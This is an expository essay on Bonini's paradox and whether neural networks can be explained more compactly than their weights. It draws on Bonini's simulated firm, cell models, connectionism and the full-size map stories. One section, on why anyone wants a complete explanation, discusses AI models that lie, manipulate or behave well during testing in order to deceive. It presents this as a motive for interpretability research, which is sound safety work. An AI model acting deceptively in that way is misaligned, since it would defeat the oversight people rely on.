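# Bonini's Paradox and the Objection That a Complete Explanation of a Neural Network Is the Network

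## The objection and what it assumes

Bonini's paradox is the observation that a fully realistic model of a process is as hard to understand as the process itself. It is named after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who published a computer simulation of a company in 1963. Writers often illustrate it with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the country it shows. The paradox has become an objection to research that tries to explain how artificial neural networks work. The objection is that a complete explanation of a network would be as large and as hard to understand as the network, and so would explain nothing.

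### Weights, and why having them is not enough

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from a great many small steps. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or numbers that stand for the words of a sentence. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the outcome on. After several layers, the network produces more numbers, such as scores for "cat" and "dog" or a probability for every word that might come next. Most of the network's weights (also called parameters) are the multipliers in these steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to synapses because each one sets how strongly one unit acts on another.

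A training program, not a person, sets the network's weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers write this procedure and choose the examples, but they do not write the solution it produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

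Once training ends, the weights and wiring determine everything the network computes. Anyone who has the file can run the network, stop it halfway, read any number inside it, change that number and watch what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to being a physicist who could see every subatomic particle with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Researchers have far better access to a network than any biologist has to a brain, but this does not seem to help much. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, grant that we can have a complete description of a network in this sense. But they add that, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations, we still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog or chooses one move over another in the board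 game Go.

A small case gives an idea of the scale. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 small in February 2019. The model works with a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, reads up to 1,024 of them at a time, and represents each one as a list of 768 numbers, which it passes through 12 layers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) sets out the full sum:

768 × (50,257 + 1,024) + 12 × (12 × 768² + 13 × 768) + 2 × 768 = 124,439,808

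About 39 million of these weights are in the tables that turn words and positions into numbers, and about 85 million are in the 12 layers. At 500 weights to a page, all 124 million would fill 248,000 pages of decimals, or roughly 500 volumes of 500 pages each. A person who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would need about a year and five months to finish them. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes. At the common rate of two bytes per weight, one terabyte would fill a billion such pages.

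Those volumes are hard to understand both because they are long and because their decimals mean nothing to the reader. In the discussion under *Sparsify: A Mechanistic Interpretability Research Agenda*, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey distinguishes a mathematical description, which states what a network is in terms of certain mathematical objects, from a semantic description, which states what those objects mean. Sharkey says that understanding requires both. A list of weights is only a mathematical description.

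Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply what is missing by explaining what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts. It relies on two notions, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curved edge. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activity, meaning a characteristic pattern across many units that can be more or less strongly present. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as combining the features for a snout, fur and eyes into a feature for a dog's head. Researchers hope that features and circuits can do for a network what variables and subroutines do for a computer program. Neither notion is as firm as one would like. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*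 (2026) says that researchers leave "feature" underdefined and use it inconsistently. This matters whenever someone claims to have found all of a network's features.

### The argument in steps

AI Frontiers makes one version of the objection, arguing that a model of terabytes is unlikely to be reducible to an explanation of about a paragraph. A commenter on Sharkey's agenda put the objection more precisely, writing that there are good a priori reasons to think a full explanation of a network's behaviour cannot be much smaller than the network. By the commenter's reasoning, a 10-terabyte model should need a manual of around 10 terabytes, or about 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable.

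Both versions leave some of their assumptions unstated. With those filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. An explanation of a network must account for everything the network does, on every input. (This is the completeness premise.)
2. No description much shorter than the network accounts for everything it does. (The no-shortcut premise.)
3. So an explanation of the network must be about as large as the network, or larger. (From 1 and 2.)
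4. A description as large as the network, or larger, is at least as hard to understand as the network. (The size premise.)
5. So an explanation of the network is at least as hard to understand as the network, and a person who could not follow the network cannot follow the explanation either. (From 3 and 4.)

The three premises together imply the conclusion, which fails if any one of them is false. If the completeness premise is false, a two-page account of a single behaviour, such as how a language model closes its brackets, might still be an explanation, even if a full account would fill a library. If the no-shortcut premise is false, a complete account could be brief, in the way that one equation and a starting position give every later position of an ideal pendulum. If only the size premise is false, the explanation is as long as the objection implies, but a reader can still navigate it.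 *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this possibility by comparing a network's features to a large database, which can have an enormous number of entries and remain understandable because it has a structure.

The no-shortcut premise rules out only explanations that are "much shorter" than the network, so the argument can tolerate some compression. The commenter allowed that human concepts might shrink the manual by a factor of 100, which would still leave 100,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*. But ruling out a one-paragraph explanation, as AI Frontiers does, rules out little. A gigabyte of text is a million times longer than a one-kilobyte paragraph and a thousand times shorter than a terabyte of weights. The objection holds only if there is no explanation of any length between the paragraph and the network, or at least none short enough for a person or a team to work through.

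### Length, difficulty and faithfulness

It is easy here to confuse how long an explanation is, how hard it is to follow, and how well it fits the network.

Length is the simplest of these, and is usually measured as description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of a thing in a fixed language. This number does not depend on who reads the description.

An explanation's difficulty depends on the reader and does not always increase with its length. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that it is not obvious that the zip file gives anyone more understanding. A textbook proof with every step written out is longer than the journal version, but most people find it easier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it.

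Faithfulness is how well an explanation fits the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match those inside the network. They define explanatory faithfulness as a close match, at each layer, between the values the explanation gives and the values the network produces, for inputs from a stated range. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the inputs, so an explanation can be faithful on ordinary English prose but not on computer code.

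A network that multiplies any two two-digit numbers correctly might do long multiplication, or it might look up each answer in a table of all 8,100. Both explanations predict every output, so both are faithful in output, but at most one can be faithful in mechanism. Deciding between them requires looking inside the network, where long multiplication would leave partial products among the intermediate numbers and a table would not. If the network uses the table, the rule of multiplication is a very short description that is faithful in output, but a description faithful in mechanism may have to list thousands of entries.

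In the argument above, the completeness premise demands faithfulness, the no-shortcut premise ties faithfulness to length, and the size premise ties length to difficulty. But "everything the network does" could mean only its outputs, or its outputs and all of its inner steps, and the no-shortcut premise might be false on one reading and true on the other. Another commenter under Sharkey's agenda made the related point that the shortest program that performs as well as a given network probably looks nothing like a neural network. (Equal performance is a looser standard than identical output, since two programs can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.) Such a program might be a good shortcut to the behaviour, but we might learn nothing from it about how the network produces that behaviour.

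A full trace of a network's computation on an input, with every multiplication and addition in order, is certain to pass every test of faithfulness. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". They rate it accurate, precise and falsifiable but highly complex, and say that researchers would prefer a compact explanation in terms of features.

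### Why anyone wants a complete explanation

The demand for a complete explanation comes mostly from safety research, where people would like to establish that a network will never do certain things. Olah's examples are lying and manipulating us. Such claims cover every input, including those nobody has tried. Olah notes that machine learning normally deals in averages over a known range of inputs, but the worry here is about the worst case outside that range. Barez and colleagues add that the standard behavioural measures, such as having testers try to provoke bad outputs, are not robust against a model that behaves well in order to deceive.

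Finding machinery for deception once is enough to show that a network contains it, but ruling it out requires looking everywhere. If an explanation covers 99 percent of the network, the machinery could still be in the remaining one percent. AI Frontiers makes much the same argument against mechanistic interpretability, saying that compression loses the edge cases, where the risks often arise. Critics and enthusiasts therefore agree that the unexplained part matters, but disagree about whether anyone can eliminate it.

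The most explicit plan for getting rid of it is enumerative safety, the hope of listing all of a network's features to rule out dangerous ones. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) traces the approach to work at the AI company Anthropic on superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls the plan an "ambitious dream", in which a complete list of features yields an explanation that humans can understand, and with it a guarantee against behaviours such as deception. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a more procedural version, which is to enumerate all the features and then inspect those related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. Both versions require a complete list, and even that might not be enough,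 because harmless features could combine into a harmful computation. The list would also need to include the circuits that connect the features.

Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and others have since doubted it. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the underlying assumption that features capture everything a network does. Its author thinks weaker versions of the assumption are probably true but the strong ones probably aren't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, researchers have given up hope of finding one true technique and started over. But Barez and colleagues still count the pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding among the six orientations of current research.

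Not every use of an explanation requires this much. Sharkey suggested that an audit for deception might need an account of only 0.0001 percent of the network, enough to detect when the relevant circuits are active. That figure applies only if someone has already found those circuits. Interpretability methods that have to keep working while a network is trained against them might need an account of nearly all of it.

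There are four ways to answer the objection. The first is to deny the completeness premise and hold that an explanation need only cover what somebody wants to know. The second is to deny the no-shortcut premise and hold that trained networks are regular enough for a much shorter description to capture everything they do. The third is to deny the size premise, conceding that the explanation will be huge but holding that good organisation, or the help of machines, can make it easier to understand than the network. The fourth is to accept the conclusion and seek another kind of understanding, as Lillicrap and Kording do when they propose to understand networks through how they develop and learn.

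## Bonini's simulated company and the paradox named after it

Bonini built his simulated company as a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. He described it in a paper in AFIPS's *Proceedings 1962 Spring Joint Computer Conference* and in his dissertation, published in 1963 as *Simulation of information and decision systems in the firm*. He wanted to find out how information affects a company's performance. Accountants and data processing specialists agreed that it matters what information managers get, how much and how soon, but they had little evidence about the effects. The available theories were too simple for a large company, and the experiments mostly dealt with simple information in simple networks of people.

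Bonini set three requirements for a better model. It had to cover the complete firm, so that a researcher could trace an effect from one end to the other. It had to include the psychology of the people who turn information into action. It also had to be complex enough to represent the real world fairly, but this complexity turned out to conflict with traceability.

### The firm and its rules

An executive committee at the top of the simulated firm made the plans. The production side had a vice-president, a plant manager, five foremen and an industrial engineering department, which revised the standard costs (what each job was supposed to cost). The sales side had a general manager, seven district managers and about forty salesmen. The firm had about 57 decision-makers in all, counting the committee and the engineering department as one each.

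Each of them followed a fixed decision rule. One of Bonini's examples is "set price 10% above cost", which a vice-president can apply only after some part of the firm's information system has supplied a figure for cost. Other rules were much longer. Fricks (1967), in *Structural Problems in Organization Theory*, wrote out the one that the executive committee used each quarter:

1. Forecast next quarter's profit by taking the sales forecast and subtracting production costs, administrative expenses and salesmen's commissions.
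2. Set a profit goal equal to the average profit of several past quarters.
3. If the forecast reaches the goal, publish the plan.
4. If the forecast falls short, make the next adjustment on a fixed list and go back to the beginning.

The committee first cuts the standard costs of two of the five manufacturing departments. It then raises the sales forecasts for products whose sales had fallen, lowers the prices of the two products with the highest margins and, if the plan still falls short, lowers the profit goal. Four similar steps follow for the remaining departments and products. The rule reflects a psychological theory about aspirations, in which people who miss a target first search for ways to reach it and lower the target only when the search fails.

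Every adjustment also raises the committee's "index of pressure" by a fixed amount. Everyone in the firm had such an index. Bonini gave the weights for a salesman, which amount to the following formula:

pressure = 0.25 × (district manager's pressure) + 0.40 × (quota ÷ own sales, past month) + 0.10 × (average salesman's sales ÷ own sales) + 0.10 × (0.75 + share of products below 75% of quota) + 0.15 × (quota ÷ own sales, past quarter)

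Suppose a salesman who had been exactly on quota sells only 80 percent of it this month. The ratio of quota to sales rises from 1 to 1.25, which adds 0.10 to the index. If the other salesmen in the district are still selling what he used to sell, the comparison with them adds another 0.025. He may then work harder, and if his sales recover, the district average rises, which puts slightly more pressure on his colleagues. When pressure falls throughout the firm, inefficiencies such as excessive advertising or overstaffing build up.

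### Eight changes and 64 runs

Bonini programmed the firm in Fortran for an IBM 7090 computer. One run covered 108 periods, or nine years, and took about 40 seconds. He varied eight features of the firm and its surroundings, each with two settings. The settings below come from the AFIPS paper and a later review of business simulations, Mazel (1975), in *The Role of Computer Simulation in Corporate Management*.

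| What Bonini varied | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation of sales and costs | Small | Large |
| Market growth | 2% a year, with a three-year cycle | 10% a year, irregular |
| Production standards | Loose | Tight |
| How far people pass pressure to subordinates | Little | Much |
| How strongly people react to pressure | Weakly | Strongly |
| Valuation of inventory | Average cost | Last in, first out (LIFO) |
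| Whether the sales manager knows the stock level | No | Yes |
| Information used for control | Mainly current | Mainly past |

Eight features with two settings each give 2⁸ = 256 possible firms. According to Mazel, Bonini ran 64 of them, which at 40 seconds each would have taken about 43 minutes of computing. The point of such a design, called a factorial experiment, is that every run provides evidence about all eight features at once. In a balanced set of 64 runs, 32 use LIFO and 32 use average cost, and every other setting occurs equally often in both halves. The estimated effect of LIFO on profit is then

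(average profit of the 32 LIFO runs) − (average profit of the other 32 runs)

The two halves are otherwise alike, so the other features should roughly cancel out. The result is also not limited to one peculiar firm, which was Bonini's main reason for using the design.

Some of the results surprised Bonini. The simulated firm had significantly higher sales, pressure and profits when it valued the goods it sold at the cost of the units it had acquired most recently (LIFO) rather than at an average cost. Companies often choose LIFO to save tax, but this firm paid no tax. Bonini's explanation was that LIFO made reported profits fluctuate more, which kept the firm "on its toes", while averaging made profits smoother and the firm more sluggish.

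Tighter production standards cut costs, but profits did not rise. According to Bonini, cheaper production let the firm make the same profit with fewer sales, so the sales force came under less pressure and sales fell enough to cancel the saving. Telling the general sales manager how much stock the company held did not significantly affect sales or profits.

Mazel calls these results questionable, partly because 64 runs out of 256 may be too few. This complaint is less serious than it sounds. There are 37 quantities to estimate (one overall average, 8 effects of single features and 28 effects of pairs), and a well-chosen quarter of the combinations can separate them all if no large effects require three or more features to act together. Mazel's other complaint, that Bonini averaged over nine years, is harder to answer, because such an average is a poor guide to what happens in the first few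 months after a change.

### What Bonini could not trace

On page 136 of the book, Bonini admitted, "We cannot explain completely the reasons why the firm behaves in a specific fashion" (quoted in Starbuck, 2004, *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*). He added that the model was highly complex and that nobody could trace the pattern of behaviour throughout the firm or pinpoint the mechanism that caused it.

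A program can baffle the person who designed every rule in it. Given the month's figures, Bonini could have worked out by hand what any one salesman would do next. Explaining why profits rose in the sixth year of a particular run would have been much harder. Perhaps sales went up because a number of salesmen were under pressure. Their pressure depended on their quotas, their recent sales, their colleagues' sales and their managers' pressure. The managers' pressure came partly from above, and the executive committee's pressure depended on how far the profit forecast fell short of past profits. Those profits depended on earlier sales, so explaining sales in one month would require explaining sales a few months before. If each of the 57 decision-makers acted once per period, a run would contain more than 6,000 decisions, most of which would have some influence on later ones.

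The rules also contain thresholds. Suppose the profit forecast is 5 units above the goal. A 3-unit rise in costs or a 3-unit fall in revenue alone doesn't change the plan. If both happen together, the forecast drops below the goal, and the committee starts cutting standard costs and putting pressure on people. It makes little sense to ask how much of this response was due to costs and how much to revenue. In a linear model, effects add up, so one can study each cause separately. Starbuck points out that mathematicians can solve linear models with many equations, but that nearly all nonlinear functions cause insurmountable trouble. Researchers therefore tend to turn to simulation when causes are hard to separate.

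Bonini could have had the computer print every calculation, but Starbuck notes that programs take so many microscopic steps that analyzing the printout becomes a serious problem in itself. The printout would be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, which is complete and accurate but helps very little. Starbuck also cites several studies that found that understanding a program requires reasoning from assumptions to consequences and from consequences back to the assumptions responsible. A computer does the forward part flawlessly, but the researcher has to do the backward part.

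This is a problem for anyone who hopes that good labels will make a large explanation readable. Bonini had given every quantity in his program a meaning, such as a price, a quota or a level of pressure. In Sharkey's terms, he had the semantic description as well as the mathematical one, and the program was still hard to understand. It was also tiny compared with a real company, or with the record of a single run, so a description can be short and still hard to understand. If the same is true of networks, refuting the no-shortcut premise would not by itself give us an explanation we could follow, because the shortcut might be closer in difficulty to Bonini's program than to the equation of a pendulum.

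### A trend and a limit

William Starbuck had been a doctoral student alongside Bonini and had also tried to simulate a business, but abandoned the attempt. Later he and John Dutton spent six years trying to simulate a factory scheduler's behaviour, and in 1971 they published an anthology, *Computer Simulation of Human Behavior*. Starbuck named the paradox after Bonini because he first came across it in Bonini's dissertation.

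Writers usually credit two wordings of the paradox to Dutton and Starbuck. In the first, a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. In the second, which Starbuck gives in his memoir, a model that grows more realistic becomes "just as difficult to understand as the real-world processes it represents". These are different claims, though people often quote them together as if they were equivalent.

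The claim about completeness describes a trend in which each addition to a model makes it harder to understand, but it doesn't specify how much harder or where the trend ends. Starbuck's wording sets a limit, which is that a fully realistic model is as hard to understand as the process itself. (The one-to-one map in the next section illustrates this limit.) Either claim could be true without the other. Understanding might decline with every addition and yet level off well above zero. Or a fully realistic model might be as hard to understand as the world even though some steps toward it made things easier. Kepler took such a step in astronomy when he replaced circles upon circles with ellipses, which were simpler and fitted the planets better.

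The objection to explaining neural networks depends on the limiting case of Bonini's paradox, in which a complete model is as hard to understand as the thing it models. It does not follow merely from the fact that models become harder to understand as they become more complete. Someone who accepts only that trend can keep adding detail until the detail no longer justifies the added difficulty.

Bonini's own case is at most evidence for the trend. His simulated firm was, as he said, still a simplification of reality, and he lost track of what caused its behavior while it was far less detailed than a real company. It may also have been easier to understand than a real company, because he could rerun the same nine years with a different accounting method in 80 seconds, which nobody can do with a real firm.

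The population biologist Richard Levins described a related problem in 1966, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins argued that a model that tried to copy an ecosystem faithfully would have too many parameters to measure and equations that nobody could solve, and that the solutions would mean nothing to us even if we could find them. He concluded that a modeller cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together, and has to give up some of one to get more of the others. Levins preferred to give up precision. He recommended building several models of the same problem, each with different simplifications, and trusting the conclusions on which they agreed. His advice concerns which models to build, whereas Bonini's paradox concerns the difficulty of understanding a model that already exists, even when every parameter is known.

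### Experiments and simpler models

Bonini's own work contains one reply to the paradox. He could not trace how LIFO affected the firm, but he could measure whether it did, much as a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. He wanted to know the effects of eight changes, and he learned something about them without accounting for everything the firm did. The completeness premise is therefore false for a purpose like his.

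Bonini's experiment showed that LIFO raised the simulated firm's profits, but the claim that it did so by keeping the firm under pressure was his interpretation. The design allowed for a test of that claim. If LIFO works through pressure, it should help more in the runs where people react strongly to pressure than in those where they react weakly, and a factorial experiment can estimate that difference.

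Starbuck's memoir illustrates why such tests matter. In 1966 he was analyzing data from teams that had played a business game. The results did not fit his hypotheses, so he drew diagrams of the correlations, and after a couple of weeks he had a complete and logically integrated explanation. When he rechecked the calculations, he discovered that his research assistant had left out two minus signs, so he had been explaining an error. An observer who can invent a mechanism after seeing the output can apparently make almost anything look reasonable, and the more complicated the system, the more mechanisms there are to choose from.

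A further reply is to fit a simpler model to the complicated one. Specialists in simulation call this a metamodel. For Bonini's firm it could look like this, where y is average profit and each x is −1 or +1 depending on the setting of one of the eight features:

y ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₈x₈ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + … + b₇₈x₇x₈

The 37 coefficients are the 37 quantities counted above. With them, anyone can use a pocket calculator to predict the average profit of all 256 firms, including the 192 that Bonini never ran. Kleijnen, Sanchez and Lucas discuss how to choose the runs and how to check the fitted metamodel. They note that more complicated metamodels need more runs. Twenty features instead of eight would give 1,048,576 combinations, and running them all at 40 seconds each would have taken the IBM 7090 about 16 months.

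A metamodel is very short, but it is not a counterexample to the no-shortcut premise, because it predicts only one number, averaged over nine years, and only for the settings Bonini chose. It does not cover what happens in month 70, or under a third method of valuing inventory. Within its range, its output may be roughly faithful, but its mechanism is not faithful at all, since no step in its arithmetic corresponds to a salesman or a quota. Some people in the field had doubts from the beginning about how far experiments could go. *Some Comments on the Simulation of Management Control Systems*, an article from the early 1960s, was optimistic about simulation but questioned whether experimentation could "overwhelm" the problem without a general theory. It also rated designing an investigation as at least as difficult as building a valid simulator.

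### Cells in place of companies

Biologists are now having much the same argument about simulated cells. In 2012 researchers published a model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* that covers its complete cell cycle, and a more recent model simulates a cell with a minimal genome in space as well as time. Both track thousands of kinds of molecules. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) call these models substantial technical achievements that have so far yielded little biological understanding.

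Gelens and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a much smaller system, the chemical oscillator that drives cell division in frog embryos. They compare a detailed model, which represents the individual reactions with five variables and 13 adjustable parameters, to a simpler one with two variables and three adjustable parameters. The simpler model replaces a group of reactions with a single response curve that experimenters had measured directly. Both reproduce a cycle of about 40 minutes.

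They then asked how tightly the 40-minute cycle constrains the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a protein called cyclin. In the detailed model, about 85 percent of the pairs of rates they scanned could produce the right period with some setting of the other 11 parameters. In the simpler model, only about 2 percent could. A detailed model can therefore match the data with nearly any values for these rates, so the match is poor evidence that the modellers have found the right ones.

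One could object that the comparison is unfair, since the simpler model had an extra measurement. Gelens and colleagues reply that the detailed model could not make good use of it. In that model, 11 parameters jointly determine the response curve, and a great many combinations of them produce the same curve, so fitting it would leave the parameters mostly unconstrained. This seems right, but they report no run in which the detailed model received the same data, so we don't know how far the 85 percent would have fallen.

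Unlike Starbuck, they blame the number of parameters and the time each simulation takes, rather than size as such. Some simulations of the cell's internal skeleton contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins, yet researchers understand them fairly well because a handful of measurable parameters govern them all. Researchers can vary these parameters systematically and map which settings produce which structures. They cannot do this for a whole-cell model, which has thousands of parameters and takes hours to run each simulation. This counts against any version of the size premise that considers only how many parts a model has. It counts less against the version in this argument, which concerns the length of a description, because a few rules that apply to every filament make a short description.

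Gelens and colleagues say that their claim is contingent and that whole-cell models may well become understandable. They propose building a series of simpler versions of each large model and checking at each step whether the behaviour survives, which shows whether any of the parts left out were responsible for it. They also recommend looking for the few parameters that control the behaviour and for the thresholds at which it changes. They accept that the detailed model sometimes has to be built first, because it can show which simplifications are safe. On this view, a complete simulation is something to develop an explanation from, and Bonini's mistake, if he made one, was to stop at the simulation.

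Biologists modelling a cell have to infer its reaction rates, whereas researchers know every weight in an artificial neural network exactly. Gelens and colleagues separate the problem of determining a model's parameters from the problem of seeing how those parameters produce its behaviour, and they note that a model without the first problem can still be a black box. A trained network studied for its own sake has only the second problem, but a network offered as a model of something else, such as the mind, has both.

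### Networks as theories of the mind

Psychologists faced both problems in the 1990s, after they had trained networks to imitate a range of human abilities. A well-known network that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published in 1989 learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words and reproduced many of the patterns in how quickly and accurately people read. Its supporters saw it as an account of how people read. Critics replied that it replaced one thing nobody understood with another.

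Michael McCloskey made this case in 1991, in *Networks and Theories*. He granted that the network's designers could describe its layout, its training procedure and the words they had trained it on. But that description did not explain how the trained network turned spelling into sound, what its weights encoded, or which of its properties were essential to its success. McCloskey concluded that such a network is neither a theory of a human ability nor a simulation of a theory. He thought it could still be useful, like an animal model in medicine, as a simpler system that researchers can take apart and experiment on, though they would have to work out the theory themselves.

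Seidenberg replied in 1993 that critics should look for the theory in general principles about how the architecture, the learning procedure and the training examples together lead to the behaviour, rather than in the weights of one particular network. Lillicrap and Kording later said something similar about understanding networks in general. Such principles would explain why networks of that kind turn out as they do, while leaving the individual network unexplained. That may be enough to explain why people learn regular spellings faster than irregular ones, but not what a given unit contributes when the network reads "pint".

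Christopher Green made a different point in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998). He argued that in an ordinary scientific theory, the unobservable things the theory postulates are fairly closely tied to the observations it explains. A network has hundreds of units and connections, and most of them are optional, because a modeller could add or remove some without affecting the fit to the data. It is therefore unclear what we can learn about the mind from the network's success. Green suggested that the units would have a definite meaning if modellers took them literally as models of nerve cells, but few psychologists were willing to do that. Gelens and colleagues now raise a similar worry about the 11 parameters of the frog oscillator.

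Michael Dawson, a psychologist at the University of Alberta, discussed Bonini's paradox by name and considered it a serious risk for this kind of research, because a psychologist who trains a network but cannot explain it has gained nothing. His answer was to interpret the network by examining what its hidden units (the units between the input and the output) respond to.

He and his colleagues, with Istvan Berkeley as first author, reported one such attempt in 1995. They trained a network on 576 short logic problems that William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had devised. Each problem was an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and the network had to identify which of four types it was and whether it was valid. The network had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units, with 170 connections between successive layers. It learned to classify the problems correctly.

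Berkeley and his colleagues drew a plot for each hidden unit to see what it was doing. They presented all 576 problems to the network and marked each as a dot, placed further to the right the more active the unit became. They scattered the dots vertically at random so they would not overlap. The dots fell into bands with gaps between them, whereas they would have formed a cloud if the unit's activity had varied smoothly from one problem to the next.

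The researchers then checked what the problems in each band had in common. A band might contain only problems with a particular connective, such as "or", in the first premise. They could interpret almost all of the bands this way, and they used the bands to explain how the network classified the problems. The plots contain 5,760 dots, ten for each problem, but a much shorter list of bands and their meanings accounts for most of what matters about them.

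The no-shortcut premise therefore looks doubtful for this network. The network is also easier to explain than Bonini's firm, even though Bonini wrote the firm's rules himself and nobody wrote the network's. This must be partly because the network's computation is so shallow. Information passes through one hidden layer and out again, without the loops that kept the effects of a missed quota moving around Bonini's company for nine years.

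Two features of the experiment make it hard to generalise from. The 576 problems were the whole task, so Berkeley and his colleagues could check every case, which nobody can do for a system that accepts any English sentence. They also used unusual units, which responded strongly only when their total input was close to one particular value. In most networks of the time, a unit's activity kept rising as its total input rose. Dawson and his colleagues regarded the unusual units as an advantage because they seemed to make the bands sharper and easier to read. But choosing a network that was easier to interpret avoided some of the difficulty, and someone who has to explain an existing network cannot make that choice.

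## The map as large as the country

In chapter XI of *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), Lewis Carroll imagined the limit that Starbuck's wording describes, where a model is as hard to deal with as the thing it represents. An old man known as Mein Herr asks the narrator for the largest map that would be really useful, and the narrator suggests six inches to the mile. Mein Herr replies that his people made maps at six yards to the mile, then a hundred yards, and finally a mile to the mile. They have never spread the last one out, because the farmers objected that it would cover the country and shut out the sunlight. They now use the country as its own map, which he says does "nearly as well".

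Shortly before this, Mein Herr mentions that he had lost his way and was consulting a pocket-map. Carroll doesn't comment on it, but Mein Herr was relying on a small map even though his nation has a perfect one.

Jorge Luis Borges's "On Exactitude in Science" (1946) is a single paragraph that Borges presented as an extract from a travel book of 1658. The cartographers of an empire draw a map of one province that fills a city, and a map of the empire that fills a province. Still dissatisfied, they make one that coincides with the empire point for point. Later generations, who care less for cartography, abandon this map to the weather, and animals and beggars live in its remains in the western deserts. These generations find the map "Useless" in the translation at the Walker Art Center, and "cumbersome" in the one reproduced in UBC's *What is a Map of Empire?*. Borges wrote *inútil*, so "useless"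 is closer. The difference matters because a cumbersome map might be worth having in a better format.

### What is wrong with a full-size map

Suppose the country is a square 500 km across and the cartographers use ordinary office paper, which weighs 80 grams per square metre.

| Scale | Width of the sheet | Weight of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1:50,000, a common scale for walkers | 10 m | 8 kg |
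| Six inches to the mile (1:10,560) | 47 m | 180 kg |
| Six yards to the mile (about 1:293) | 1.7 km | 230 tonnes |
| A hundred yards to the mile (1:17.6) | 28 km | 65,000 tonnes |
| A mile to the mile (1:1) | 500 km | 20 million tonnes |

A one-to-one map on paper would be too large to handle, but the farmers would not object to one stored on a hard disk. A copy of GPT-2 small takes up about 250 megabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a phone. If size were the only problem with the one-to-one map, we could learn nothing about networks from it.

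Consulting the map also takes as long as walking the land. Someone who follows a road from one edge to the other at 5 km an hour needs 100 hours. On the 1:50,000 sheet, the same road is 10 m long and takes about seven seconds at the same pace. This fault does carry over to networks, at least for a reader who insists on following every step. GPT-2 small performs more than 120 million multiplications to produce one word. A computer does them in a fraction of a second, but a person trying to understand them by checking one per second, without sleeping, would need nearly four years.

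The map's other fault is that it leaves nothing out. A walker wants paths and rivers, but the full-size map shows every pebble as prominently as the river. Peters (2008), in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*, quotes an example from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who wrote in 1899 that a shop's ledger is a better record of its transactions than any number of phonographs and film machines set up to record them. A shopkeeper can look up what a customer owes in the ledger. With only the recordings, however small they were, the shopkeeper would have to watch them all and write the ledger.

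So the story does show that a representation helps by leaving things out. What it can leave out depends on who is using it and why, though philosophers disagree about which details an explanation needs. *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks, 2018) quotes a 1965 definition by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, under which one thing is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions of interest about the other. By that standard, the completeness premise describes an observer who is interested in everything. Even a safety auditor who wants to rule out deception on every input probably doesn't care how the network chooses between "big" and "large".

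The people in both stories also didn't need a map to stand in for the land, because they were already there. A bulky record can be very useful to someone far away. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish king could not go and see his overseas possessions himself. Peters describes how the crown kept a master map of them and ordered every returning captain to supply corrections from the ship's log.

Laying the map on the land creates further problems. Umberto Eco described some of them in a comic essay on why nobody could draw a full-size map of an empire. In a passage that Concannon and Mazurek quote, the emperor's subjects live underneath the map and cannot move, because any movement would change the positions it describes. A trained network is easier to map in this respect because its weights are fixed. But its activity differs with every input, so a complete record of that activity would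 need a new map for each one.

Royce had a different puzzle, about a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. Peters notes that scholars sometimes confuse this map with Borges's. Royce's map would have to show itself, including the picture of itself, and so on without end. Alfred Korzybski, who coined the phrase "the map is not the territory", made the same point about any ideally correct map, and The Map Room's *A Deep Dive on 'The Map Is Not the Territory'* quotes the passage in full. The regress starts only because the map is part of what it maps, so it does not arise for an explanation outside the network.

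### A copy that runs

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar point about a cat rather than a country. In *The Role of Models in Science* (1945), they wrote that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat", as quoted by Today in Science History. A material model is a physical stand-in rather than a set of equations. BioMed Central's *How to model a cat and how not* (2014) describes the two men as founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

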